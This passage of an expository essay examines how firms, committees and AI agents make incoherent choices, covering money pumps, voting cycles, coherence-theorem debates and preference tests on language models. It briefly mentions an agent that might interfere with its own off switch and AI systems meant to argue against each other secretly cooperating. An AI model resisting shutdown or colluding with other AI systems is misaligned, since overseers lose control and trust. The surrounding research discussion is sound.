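| A only | +2 | −8 | +2 | −6 |
| B only | −2 | +4 | −6 | +2 |
| Both | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

This has the same structure as Case 4. Each department does better by its own measure, whatever the other does, but together they save the same number of children and four fewer old people. No relative value of children and old people can justify that if old people's lives have any value. Yudkowsky allows that someone might divide the groups further, for example by valuing girls and boys differently, but those values would also have to be consistent.

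### Unknown, forbidden or out of reach

An observer testing for this kind of failure should first look for an alternative that every part of the system prefers to the present outcome. Whether one exists depends on whom the observer counts as a part. Yildiz's examples also include competition between companies, which can work like Case 4. Suppose two sellers can each supply 3 or 4 units at no cost, and the price is $12 minus the number of units they supply together. If both supply 3, the price is $6 and each earns $18. A seller who raises supply to 4 earns $20 and leaves the other with $15, so both supply 4, the price falls to $4 and each earns $16. This outcome is dominated for the sellers but better for their customers, who get eight units at $4 instead of six at $6.

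If there is an alternative that every part prefers, the observer should ask why the system isn't there. The parts may not know about it, as in Case 1 with a common objective, and then telling them about it, with scores they believe, should be enough. Or a rule may forbid it, and then lifting the rule should be enough. Neither remedy works in Case 4, because both departments already know about 00 and nothing forbids it. Neither department can get the firm there by changing only its own decision, so they would have to make a package move, and something would have to keep them there afterwards.

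An experimenter can tell these situations apart by lifting any rule against the better alternative, putting the system there, and watching whether it stays. With a common objective, the firm in Case 1 stays at 11. The firm in Case 4 leaves 00 as soon as either department gets a turn.

The difference also shows up in the random squares used earlier to count loops, in which two departments with unrelated scores each control one decision. For 11 to be stable although both departments prefer 00, A must rank 00 above 11 and 11 above 01, and B must rank 00 above 11 and 11 above 10. Each ranking has a chance of 1 in 6, so the chance of both is 1 in 36. The same chance applies to each of the four corners, so one square in nine has a stable outcome that is worse for both departments than the opposite corner. Loops are only slightly more common, at one in eight.

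The better corner is itself stable if A scores lower at 10 than at 00 and B scores lower at 01 than at 00. Each condition has a 3 in 4 chance of holding, since the missing score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the four. So in 9 of every 16 such squares, the departments would stay at the better corner once they got there. In the other 7, at least one of them would leave, as both would in Case 4.

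American life-saving programmes have a mixture of these problems, and Graham's *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008) proposes a remedy for each. To show regulators which opportunities they are missing, a committee at the Institute of Medicine would regularly publish a ranking of life-saving measures by cost-effectiveness. Some laws forbid agencies to weigh costs against benefits, and Graham wants Congress to require it generally. The third problem is that nobody can move money from one programme to another. Critics of the 1996 estimate point out that when a chemical company spends less on cleaning up a waste site, the savings don't go to flu vaccines. Graham's answer is "risk trading", which would let a company replace a legal obligation with a plan that saved more lives. A 1996 law already allows something similar for radon, a radioactive gas. States may leave some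 of it in drinking water in exchange for larger reductions in indoor air, although Graham reports that the EPA has been slow to implement this.

Graham also says that risk trading would be of little use if every trade had to leave nobody worse off. Graham's test is whether the gains to society, and to the poor, are large enough that the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. So Graham expects many of the best trades to have losers. The losers have reason to object, and to that extent the American pattern is closer to Case 1 with vetoes than to Case 4. The estimate of 60,200 lives measures how far the country falls short of a total that no single agency is responsible for raising. It doesn't show that the agencies, or the people they protect, would all prefer a different allocation.

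## Could an outsider profit from the pattern?

The money pump is the standard way to show that a chooser's preferences are inconsistent, so it seems a natural test for an organization too. An outsider charges the firm for every change and sees whether it returns to its starting point with less money. Three of the four constructed firms fail this test, each for a different reason. In one of them, both departments want exactly the same thing.

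### A fee for every change

Suppose a contractor carries out all changes and charges each department 1 point per move. The departments subtract the fee from whatever score they care about and otherwise behave as before.

The firm in Case 1 is stuck at 00, two changes away from the better policy 11. The contractor can't sell it a single change, because neither department wants to move alone. If both departments care about the total, the contractor can sell them both changes together, but only once, so this is an ordinary sale. If the departments have separate scores and vetoes, B refuses the joint change too.

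In Case 2, two departments share an objective but keep colliding over one job. At 00, each expects the total to rise from 6 to 16, so each pays the contractor 1 and moves, but the total stays at 6. The contractor earns 2 a round, and 4 by the time the firm returns to 00. Each department expects a gain of 10, so it would pay any fee below 10, even though the firm makes a loss at any fee above 3.

In case 3, A wants the two choices to match and B wants them to differ. The choices return to where they started after four moves, so the contractor earns 4 per cycle. Here each department gets what it paid for, at least until the other responds. A gains 8 from each of its moves, and B gains 6 from each of its own. A contractor who knew the scores could charge just under those amounts and collect almost 28 per cycle, leaving each department with barely more than 1 per turn, its worst score in the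 table.

In Case 4, the firm with the shared record format, the contractor can charge repeatedly for the same change. From 00, A pays 1 to raise its score by 2, B does the same, and at 11 neither wants to move again. The contractor then offers to return both departments to the shared format at the same time, for 1 each. Both accept because each score would rise from 3 to 6. At 00, A can again raise its score from 6 to 8 by switching to a private format, so the firm returns to 11. Each cycle costs the firm 4.

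| Case | Route | Fees per lap | Highest fee the movers accept | Smallest repair that ends the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays at 00 | 0 | – | none needed |
| 2 | 00, 11, 00 | 4 | just under 10 | current information, with the departments taking turns |
| 3 | 00, 01, 11, 10, 00 | 4 | just under 6 for B, 8 for A | a common objective |
| 4 | 00, 10, 11, 00 | 4 | just under 2 for a single move, 3 each for the package | a binding agreement to stay at 00 |

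The contractor earns 4 a lap from each of three very different firms, so a successful pump doesn't show that anyone has incoherent preferences. In Case 2, a single ranking describes what both departments want. In Case 3, the firm's moves form a cycle although neither department's preferences do. In Case 4, the potential function fits every move until the contractor sells a package. A failed pump proves little either. In Case 1 with vetoes, the contractor earns nothing, yet no single ranking fits the firm's choices.

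The repair that stops the payments is much better evidence about the cause, provided the experimenter tries the repairs in a sensible order. A common objective would end the losses in both Case 3 and Case 4, so an experimenter who changed the incentives first couldn't tell the two cases apart. After information and turns, the next repair to try is an enforceable agreement without side payments. In Case 4, both departments would agree to stay at 00. In Case 3, B would refuse, because it scores 1 a turn at 00 and 3.5 a turn, after fees, by going round. Both departments would agree to go round half as often, but that would only halve the fees.

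Case 4 also shows that a firm can be better off with the pump than without it. Over a lap, the firm scores 12, 9 and 6, or 23 in total after fees. Without the contractor, it would have stayed at 11 and scored 18 over the same three turns. It loses only relative to the 36 it could have scored by staying at 00.

### Who pays

The firm can lose money even if nobody sets out to exploit it. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page from a site that explained ideas in mathematics and AI, repeats an example by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Somebody who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxi rides. The drivers charge the normal fare and don't need to know the passenger's preferences.

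Toolmakers, software suppliers and consultants can act as the driver in a firm, and so can its own staff. Boeing's engineers, for instance, were paid as usual for their rework on the 767-F.

The owners bear the loss, and they may find it hard to spot. Every invoice in Case 3 is good value to the department that approved it, which paid 1 for a gain of 6 or 8. An auditor who checked the invoices one at a time would pass them all. To see the waste, someone has to add up a whole lap and notice that the firm is back where it began.

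The maximum loss depends on whose budget the fee comes from. If B pays its own fees, a fee of 7 would stop it from moving in Case 3, because it gains only 6, and the firm would settle. If head office pays, B has no reason to stop at any fee. A fee of 9 would then take 36 a lap, which is the two departments' entire combined score.

### Steering a group by the order of its votes

Committees that decide by majority can be open to the same treatment. Suppose three members have to choose a supplier, and rank the candidates like this:

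| Member | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Members 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, members 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and members 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. The majority therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although every member has a consistent ranking. The French mathematician Condorcet described such voting cycles in the eighteenth century.

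A salesman could collect money from this committee. The committee starts with X, and he offers to replace it with Z if each member who votes for the change pays $1. Members 2 and 3 accept. Members 1 and 2 then pay to replace Z with Y, and members 1 and 3 pay to replace Y with X. The committee has X again and each member is $2 poorer. Cycles are fairly uncommon in groups this small. With three members and three options, 12 of the 216 (6 × 6 × 6) possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or one in 18.

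A chairperson can profit from the cycle without charging anybody, by choosing the order of the votes. If the committee compares two suppliers and then compares the winner with the third, the supplier that enters last always wins. A chair who wants Z puts X against Y, which X wins, and then puts X against Z, which Z wins.

Michael Levine and Charles Plott used an agenda in this way on a large flying club they belonged to, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club had to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Preliminary meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed one to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

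A single meeting could have gone Plott and Levine's way by luck, so they ran laboratory experiments with committees and concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". But they found the agenda's influence only within a range of circumstances whose limits they didn't know, and they acknowledge that their principles for predicting it need improvement.

Their committees voted between sets of options and narrowed the field vote by vote, which gives the person who writes the agenda a lot of freedom. If every vote splits the remaining options into two groups, there are 3 possible agendas for three options, 15 for four and 105 for five. Voting between sets also means that the order of votes can matter even when there is no cycle. If member 2 in the example above instead prefers Y, then X, then Z, and the other two rankings stay the same, X beats each of the others in a direct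 vote. But if the first vote is between X and the group of Y and Z, and all members vote for the group that contains their favourite, members 2 and 3 reject X. Y then beats Z, so the committee chooses Y, although two of its three members prefer X.

Predicting such a result requires knowing how people choose between sets. Some may vote for the set with their favourite option, and others may vote against the set with their least favourite. Plott and Levine allowed for this by treating each member's choice of rule as random. Take a club of 90 with 30 members of each type in the last example. If 80% of them vote by their favourite and the rest avoid their worst option, an average of 48 vote against X and it is usually eliminated. If only 70% vote by their favourite, an average of 42 vote against X and it usually survives. An agenda that works on one club could therefore fail on another with the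 same preferences.

Real committees make poor test cases because outsiders rarely know what the members want. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) make this point about legislatures, where members may also vote to build a reputation. They designed an experiment with anonymous decisions in which only one committee member could set the order of proposals. They wanted to find out whether members who trade favours give that person more influence, and why members might discriminate against that person.

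### What stops a pump

Foresight can protect a committee, but not always. In the example without a cycle, member 3 can work out that rejecting X will lead to Y, the option member 3 likes least. Member 3 therefore votes for X in the first round, and X wins. If there is a cycle, foresight only changes which agenda the chair has to use:

| Supplier that enters last | Winner if members vote for what they prefer at each step | Winner if all members look ahead |
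|---|---|---|
| X | X | Z |
| Y | Y | X |
| Z | Z | Y |

A chair who wants Z and knows that the members look ahead brings in X last. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a 1987 political science article, reports that theorists had expected strategic voting to reduce an agenda setter's power considerably. They had assumed one special type of agenda, and Congress often uses others. The agenda has more influence, even over members who vote strategically, when it can take any form that ordinary parliamentary practice allows.

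Foresight also has mixed effects on the three firms that pay. In Case 2, one message is enough, because a department that knew the other was about to take the job would leave it alone. In Case 4, if A switched to a private format, it would score 8, 3 and 6 over the next three turns, or 15 after 2 in fees. Staying put would bring 18. B can do the same sum, so two departments that look ahead will both stay at 00. This works only if their managers expect to be there for the later turns. A manager who leaves after one turn does better to take 8 less the fee than 6.

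In Case 3, foresight changes nothing. If A stays at 01, it scores 1 forever, because B has no reason to leave. If they go round, A averages 5 a turn before fees and B averages 4, so both knowingly keep buying. Each department pays every second turn, so A does better to go round at any fee below 8, and B at any fee below 6. Departments that never look ahead accept the same fees.

Memory can also stop the losses, but only if a chooser with cyclic preferences acts against one of those preferences. The person who swapped fruit could have remembered starting with an apple and $10, and refused to pay for the same apple with only $7 left. But at that moment they preferred the apple to the pear, so refusing meant turning down a swap they wanted.

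The surest protection is to let each department veto any change that lowers its score. The loop in Case 3 would then end at once, because every move there hurts one department. In Case 4, B would veto A's first switch, which cuts B's score from 6 to 1. The voting committee is also safe if it requires unanimity, since each swap has one opponent. In Case 2, a veto helps because departments that have to approve each other's plans will find out that both intend to take the same job. But like the second firm in Case 1, an organization with these vetoes keeps whatever it has, even when a change would raise the total by half.

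### Remembering what was given up

That firm raises a problem for the argument that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility. The argument's first premise is that certain theorems imply that any agent that doesn't behave as an expected utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Its second is that advanced AI systems won't pursue such strategies. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejected the first premise, arguing that no such theorem exists.

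Thornley examined the usual candidates. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose them money, but these arguments restrict only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and completeness is one of the conditions the argument needs to establish.

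There is a money pump against incomplete preferences, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Case 1 can illustrate it if the firm settles disagreements by coin toss instead of veto. The firm is at 11, where A scores 16 and B scores 2, and a contractor offers a free move to 00, where each scores 6. The departments disagree, so the firm tosses a coin. If it moves to 00, the contractor offers to take it back to 11 for a fee of 1 from each department, which would leave A with 15 and B with 1. The departments disagree again, so the firm tosses again. The firm has a one in four chance of ending up back at 11 with both departments worse off than when they started.

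Thornley argues that nothing forces the firm to lose. It could adopt a rule of never taking anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up 11, it would then refuse to pay a fee to return to 11, and would stay at 00. Unlike the person with the fruit, the firm can do this without acting against any preference, because it has none between 00 and 11 with the fee. Thornley shows that the same holds for any agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. If an agent doesn't know what offers are coming, Thornley attributes its losses to ignorance, as one would for a coherent agent.

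The rule has to bind the whole firm. Department A remembers scoring 16, but it would still pay to get from 6 back to 15. Somebody therefore has to keep a list of the joint policies the firm has given up, and have the authority to refuse offers based on that list.

Yudkowsky replied that whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a pump, and the agent won't object. Thornley's rule answers this, because an agent that follows it does object when a swap would leave it worse off than an option it gave up. Shah offered a small theorem: an agent that states how much it would pay for every possible switch, and whom nobody can pump, has no preference cycles. He acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness and shared the doubts about that assumption, but he thought the doubts weren't new and that Thornley's definition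 of a coherence theorem was odd. Thornley replied that ruling out cycles is much weaker than showing that an agent maximizes expected utility.

Wentworth agrees that none of the classic theorems shows that a powerful agent must be an expected utility maximizer. He and David Lorell proposed a different starting point, without trades or a trickster, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. An agent passes through a series of states and cares only about the last one. Suppose it can reach every state from every other at each step, but always stays where it is. Staying put is optimal in every state only if all final states are equally good. The firm with vetoes behaves like this at 00 and 11. But it also turns down slightly improved versions of whichever policy it doesn't have, so assigning the two policies equal value doesn't explain its behaviour either.

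Wentworth and Lorell themselves note that the theorem allows no uncertainty and gives the agent no memory beyond its current state, but Thornley's rule depends on memory. A firm that follows the rule will sometimes choose 00 over the more expensive 11, because it earlier gave up the cheaper 11, and at other times choose the more expensive 11 over 00. It may also choose either one when offered 00 and the cheaper 11. If its values depended only on its final policy, it would have to value all three outcomes equally, but both departments prefer 11 without the fee. So no utility function over final policies fits the firm, yet it never ends up with something worse than it could have had. The two sides disagree mainly about which of these facts should count as incoherence.

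Other critics suspect that the rule gradually makes preferences complete. Once the firm has given up 11, it will always choose 00 over 11 with a fee, as if it preferred 00. After enough offers, it might behave like a maximizer. Sami Petersen's 2023 article *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* examines this using a more exact version of the rule. The agent may follow any plan it now finds acceptable, unless another such plan beat it at an earlier point. Petersen proved that an agent that follows this rule and has no cycles in its preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and extended the result to uncertain outcomes. The agent's preferences can become more complete only if new options appear, and even then the number of options that it cannot compare with one another limits how far this can go.

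One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that a future offer can decide a choice on which an agent supposedly has no preference. Suppose an agent has to choose between A and B, which it can't compare, and can later trade B for A+, an improved version of A. If the agent looks ahead, it will not choose A. Petersen answered that the agent may still end up with either B or A+, and nothing pushes it towards one of them. The commenter was worried about Thornley's plan for AI systems that have no preference between being shut down and carrying on, because an agent that steers between the two to reach a better outcome might interfere with its own off switch.

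Wentworth also objected that examples with two or three offers leave out most of the trades possible in a larger world. Petersen's proofs don't depend on the number of offers, so the objection doesn't undermine them. It is stronger when applied to a firm, where someone has to foresee the offers and remember the options.

Incomplete preferences may also cause problems unrelated to money pumps. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition conflicts with the plausible principle that anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. Suppose a committee has two members, each with a veto, and its current policy gives each a score of 4. It could instead toss a coin between two policies, one that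 scores 10 for the first member and 0 for the second, and one that does the reverse. Each member's expected score from the toss is 5, so both vote for it. Yet the committee would refuse to move to either policy directly, because the member who would score 0 would veto it.

There is also disagreement about which gambles such a chooser may take. Suppose a secret coin toss decides which of those two policies goes in which sealed envelope, and the first envelope then gains 1 point for each member. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the committee must take the first envelope, because it offers the same chance of each policy with an extra point for everyone. One could instead say that the committee may take either, since whichever way the coin fell, the members would disagree about which envelope was better.

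An observer can also make someone look irrational by insisting on an answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of collecting data for aligning AI systems with human values, in which people must prefer one of two alternatives and aren't allowed to say that they can't compare them. A fully rational person can look less than rational under that procedure. A record of the coin-tossing firm's forced choices between 00 and 11 would likewise show it reversing itself at random, even though it only lacked a shared preference.

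## Running the tests on AI models and groups of AI agents

Researchers who study the preferences of language models also rely mostly on forced choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, put the pairs in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each event. Then they looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Each event x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency, and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

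P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the averages are equal and approaches 100% as the gap between them grows. The larger the model, the better such a function predicted its choices.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked directly for preference cycles and found them in fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples of events in the largest models. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. But 500 events contain about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 0.5% would mean about 100,000 cycles.

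*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar fit for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94.4% of the others on average. Models act on their utilities less reliably when they aren't given a list of options. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little more than 60% of the time.

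### Rankings that exist only on average

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in moral judgments. They described violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and sanctity, and asked five models which of two violations was worse. Each model judged all 21 pairs in 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders.

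In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more likely answer on every pair. Coin tosses would fit a ranking in only about one set in 416, because seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings, while the answers to 21 either/or questions can come out in 2,097,152 ways. But models followed their ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

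Reversing the order in which the two violations were listed changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. An observer could call such a model coherent only by treating "loyalty listed first" and "loyalty listed second" as different outcomes, and it is hard to think of a reason to do so that an outsider could check.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models suddenly had a consistent ranking. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate ones. A constructed example with three options shows how this can happen:

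| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% | cycle: X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% | cycle: Y over X, X over Z, Z over Y |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | ranking: X, Y, Z |

Majority voting can produce an inconsistent committee from consistent members, and averaging can produce a consistent group from inconsistent ones. Mazeika and colleagues also average in *Utility Engineering*, but mainly over different presentations of the same pair. Wasson and colleagues also pooled different stories about the same principle, so their result doesn't show that the rankings in *Utility Engineering* are artificial.

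Reasoning may also make a difference. Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the first word of the answer, before the model had reasoned. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models that reason before answering satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions more often, across model families and sizes.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which economists gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend. The model's choices had an average Afriat index above 0.997, where 1 means full consistency. The experiment offered only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so it was easier to pass than a test on a household's full shopping record.

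Beliefs, like preferences, can be inconsistent. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. A bettor can charge it 30 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains, and 25 cents for one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. The bettor collects 55 cents and pays out 50 whatever the weather. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used the largest guaranteed profit of this kind to measure the incoherence of models' forecasts about stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which could increase tenfold when irrelevant details were added to the question.

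All these tests give the model its options, so they can detect inconsistent choices but not a search that missed a better option.

The tests also assume that the same chooser answers every question, which is doubtful if a model plays several roles. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment context changes which countries it prefers. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which personas such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced consistency on budget tests. He recommends testing consistency within one role at a time, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same answers in different roles. Teams of AI agents often consist of copies of one model in different roles. Such a team could make inconsistent choices even if each member is consistent, like the couples in the household surveys.

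### Incoherence as inconsistent error

Another line of research uses "incoherence" in a different sense. It began in 2023, when the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein informally surveyed 15 people. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions such as companies and governments. Five others ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This held among organizations as well as among living things and AI models.

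The survey recorded the impressions of 11 raters. Its question about coherence combined how well one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour with how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A large company that pursues many aims efficiently would rate lower only on the first. The firm in Case 3 undermines itself even though each of its departments follows one fixed score.

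Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, turned the idea into a measurement. They ask a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

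Suppose a question has a right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and the model gives the wrong one a fraction q of the time. If we write the two answers as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and measure error as squared distance from the right one, the error is 2q, the squared bias is 2q² and the variance is 2q(1 − q). Incoherence is therefore 1 − q:

| Wrong answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
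|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

By this measure, a model that is always wrong in the same way counts as perfectly coherent, while a model that is nearly always right counts as almost completely incoherent.

This is a third meaning of the word, separate from preference cycles and local optima. The constructed firms show how far apart the three are. If we write each joint policy as a pair of numbers and run each firm repeatedly, we get:

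| Firm | What happens | Cycle in the firm's moves? | Local optimum? | Incoherence by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, common objective, always starts at 00 | stays at 00, although 11 is best | no | yes | 0% |
| Case 1, common objective, starts at 10, a coin decides who moves first | ends at 00 or 11 | no | in half the runs | 50% |
| Case 3, always starts at 00, observed after one move | is at 01 every time | yes | no | 0% |

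The measure also needs a right answer to compare with. An observer who has only a record of choices can test for cycles but can't calculate bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, questions about safety, and software problems scored by automated tests. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions they mainly used a version of the formula that compares probabilities, and the squared version gave similar results.

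In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer-than-median reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much less consistent. This difference may come from the questions instead of the models, because a long argument can plausibly lead to a wider range of answers than a short one.

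The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. A bowl has only one lowest point, so none of these models' errors came from getting stuck at a local optimum.

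Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers and doesn't change the bias. If bias and variance contribute equally to the error, averaging four answers would lower incoherence from 50% to 20%. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

### What the critics dispute

RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with what people usually mean by coherence. A model with tiny errors that are almost all variance would score as highly incoherent, as the 1% row above shows, yet it could still pursue harmful goals consistently. A rock would score as perfectly coherent. RobertM also objects that the bias of the small imitating models comes from lack of ability, so it is not evidence about models with the wrong goals.

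One commenter adds that the best strategy is sometimes random. An excellent rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves, so it would score as incoherent on a measure that compares its moves with a fixed answer.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors on harder questions look less coherent. Another commenter thinks the result on longer tasks is trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes. But the simple formula above suggests that more mistakes alone would make the errors look more coherent, since q would rise and 1 − q would fall. A third commenter defends the research by arguing that if models learn the right target before they learn to pursue it reliably, their failures should look more like confusion than like competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The commenter regards the evidence for this as weak but relevant.

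A reply on the researchers' behalf acknowledged that the term "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their current summary, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and say its relationship with model intelligence is inconsistent. They call their finding about long tasks the most robust.

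### When a group counts as one agent

Repeated runs can show whether a group's errors are consistent, but not whether the group is pursuing a goal. To test that, Jørgensen and colleagues replace the group with a single decision-maker in a simplified model, change the circumstances, and check whether the model predicts how the real group responds. If it does so for every change under study, they count the group as one agent.

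A group can have an aim that none of its parts has. One common type of learning system consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for high predictions and the critic aims for accurate ones, so neither aims to maximize the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that in a simple one-step version, the pair behaves exactly like a single agent that maximizes the reward.

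Parts with the same aim may also fail to form one agent. Suppose two agents share a score of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. Each does best by matching the other, so they may both settle on 0. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick 1 for both. This is the same problem as in Case 1 with a common objective. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair does count as one agent if each assumes that the other will respond to its choice. An agent considering 1 then expects the other to follow, giving a score of 2.

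To test larger groups, they simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's score is

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens, so they disagree about the best level. Jørgensen and colleagues then taxed pollution, which lowers a by a different amount for each citizen. They asked whether a model that treats each country as one agent, with a single formula of the same form, could predict how pollution would change. A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of taxes how taxes affect each country's formula, and the researchers tested it on 500 new sets. For comparison, they used a baseline that always predicts the level of pollution without taxes.

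| Voting rule | Average error, each country as one agent | Average error, baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their own a, b and d, and payments make honest reporting their best choice. The country then chooses the level with the highest sum of scores. Adding the citizens' formulas together gives a formula of the same form, with a, b and d summed across citizens, so the country is exactly one agent even though the rule doesn't change what any citizen wants. The small remaining error comes from the learning.

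The result for the median vote is more informative, because the rule doesn't guarantee it. But the setting favours majority voting. Each citizen has one best level of pollution and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority votes can't form cycles when preferences over a single quantity have this shape. His result didn't apply to the club in Levine and Plott's experiment, which was choosing a whole fleet of aircraft.

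Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot sets the tax level. Every citizen has consistent preferences, and a permanent dictator would make the country a single agent, but nobody can predict from the taxes who will win the draw. This unpredictability is closer to variance, in Hägele and colleagues' sense, than to a preference cycle.

Five countries that each behave as one agent don't, as a group, behave as one agent either. Each country ignores the harm it does to the other four, so all five would gain if they all polluted slightly less, as in Case 4.

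Jørgensen and colleagues' framework compares stable points, so it doesn't cover groups that never settle, like the firm in Case 3. They propose applying it to teams of language models, for instance to check whether two AI systems meant to argue against each other are secretly cooperating. Their experiment, however, uses simulated voters.

### Agents that overshoot together

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of language models on a coordination problem, a guessing game in which each agent names a whole number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many of them there are. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

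This is a version of Case 2. Suppose the target is 453 and ten agents each guess 40. The sum is 400, which is too low, so they all go up to 50. Now the sum is 500, so they all go back down. Smaller steps wouldn't be enough, because ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. The agents have to behave differently from one another, although they all have the same goal.

Riedl first ran 7,150 games with agents based on GPT-4.1, in groups of 3 to 15. Each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were about 37% of those for a group of three. Riedl also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. This fits Case 2, where two departments that would otherwise collide forever can stop colliding by tossing coins.

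The main experiment tested groups of ten agents, using several different models, under three sets of instructions. Agents given only the rules of the game showed little coordinated alignment. When each agent also had a persona with its own occupation, personality and values, the agents developed stable differences. When they were also told to think about what the others might do, those differences complemented each other and served the group's goal. The agents received no additional facts about one another's guesses, so the improvement came from how they used the information they already had.

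Taking turns would be a more direct remedy. If only one agent at a time could change its guess, every "too high" or "too low" would be feedback on that agent's change, and the group could approach the target by trial and error. None of Riedl's three sets of instructions includes such a rule. Riedl also doesn't compare the groups with a single agent, so the experiment can't show whether a team is worth using for this task.

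### Groups that reverse their members' preferences

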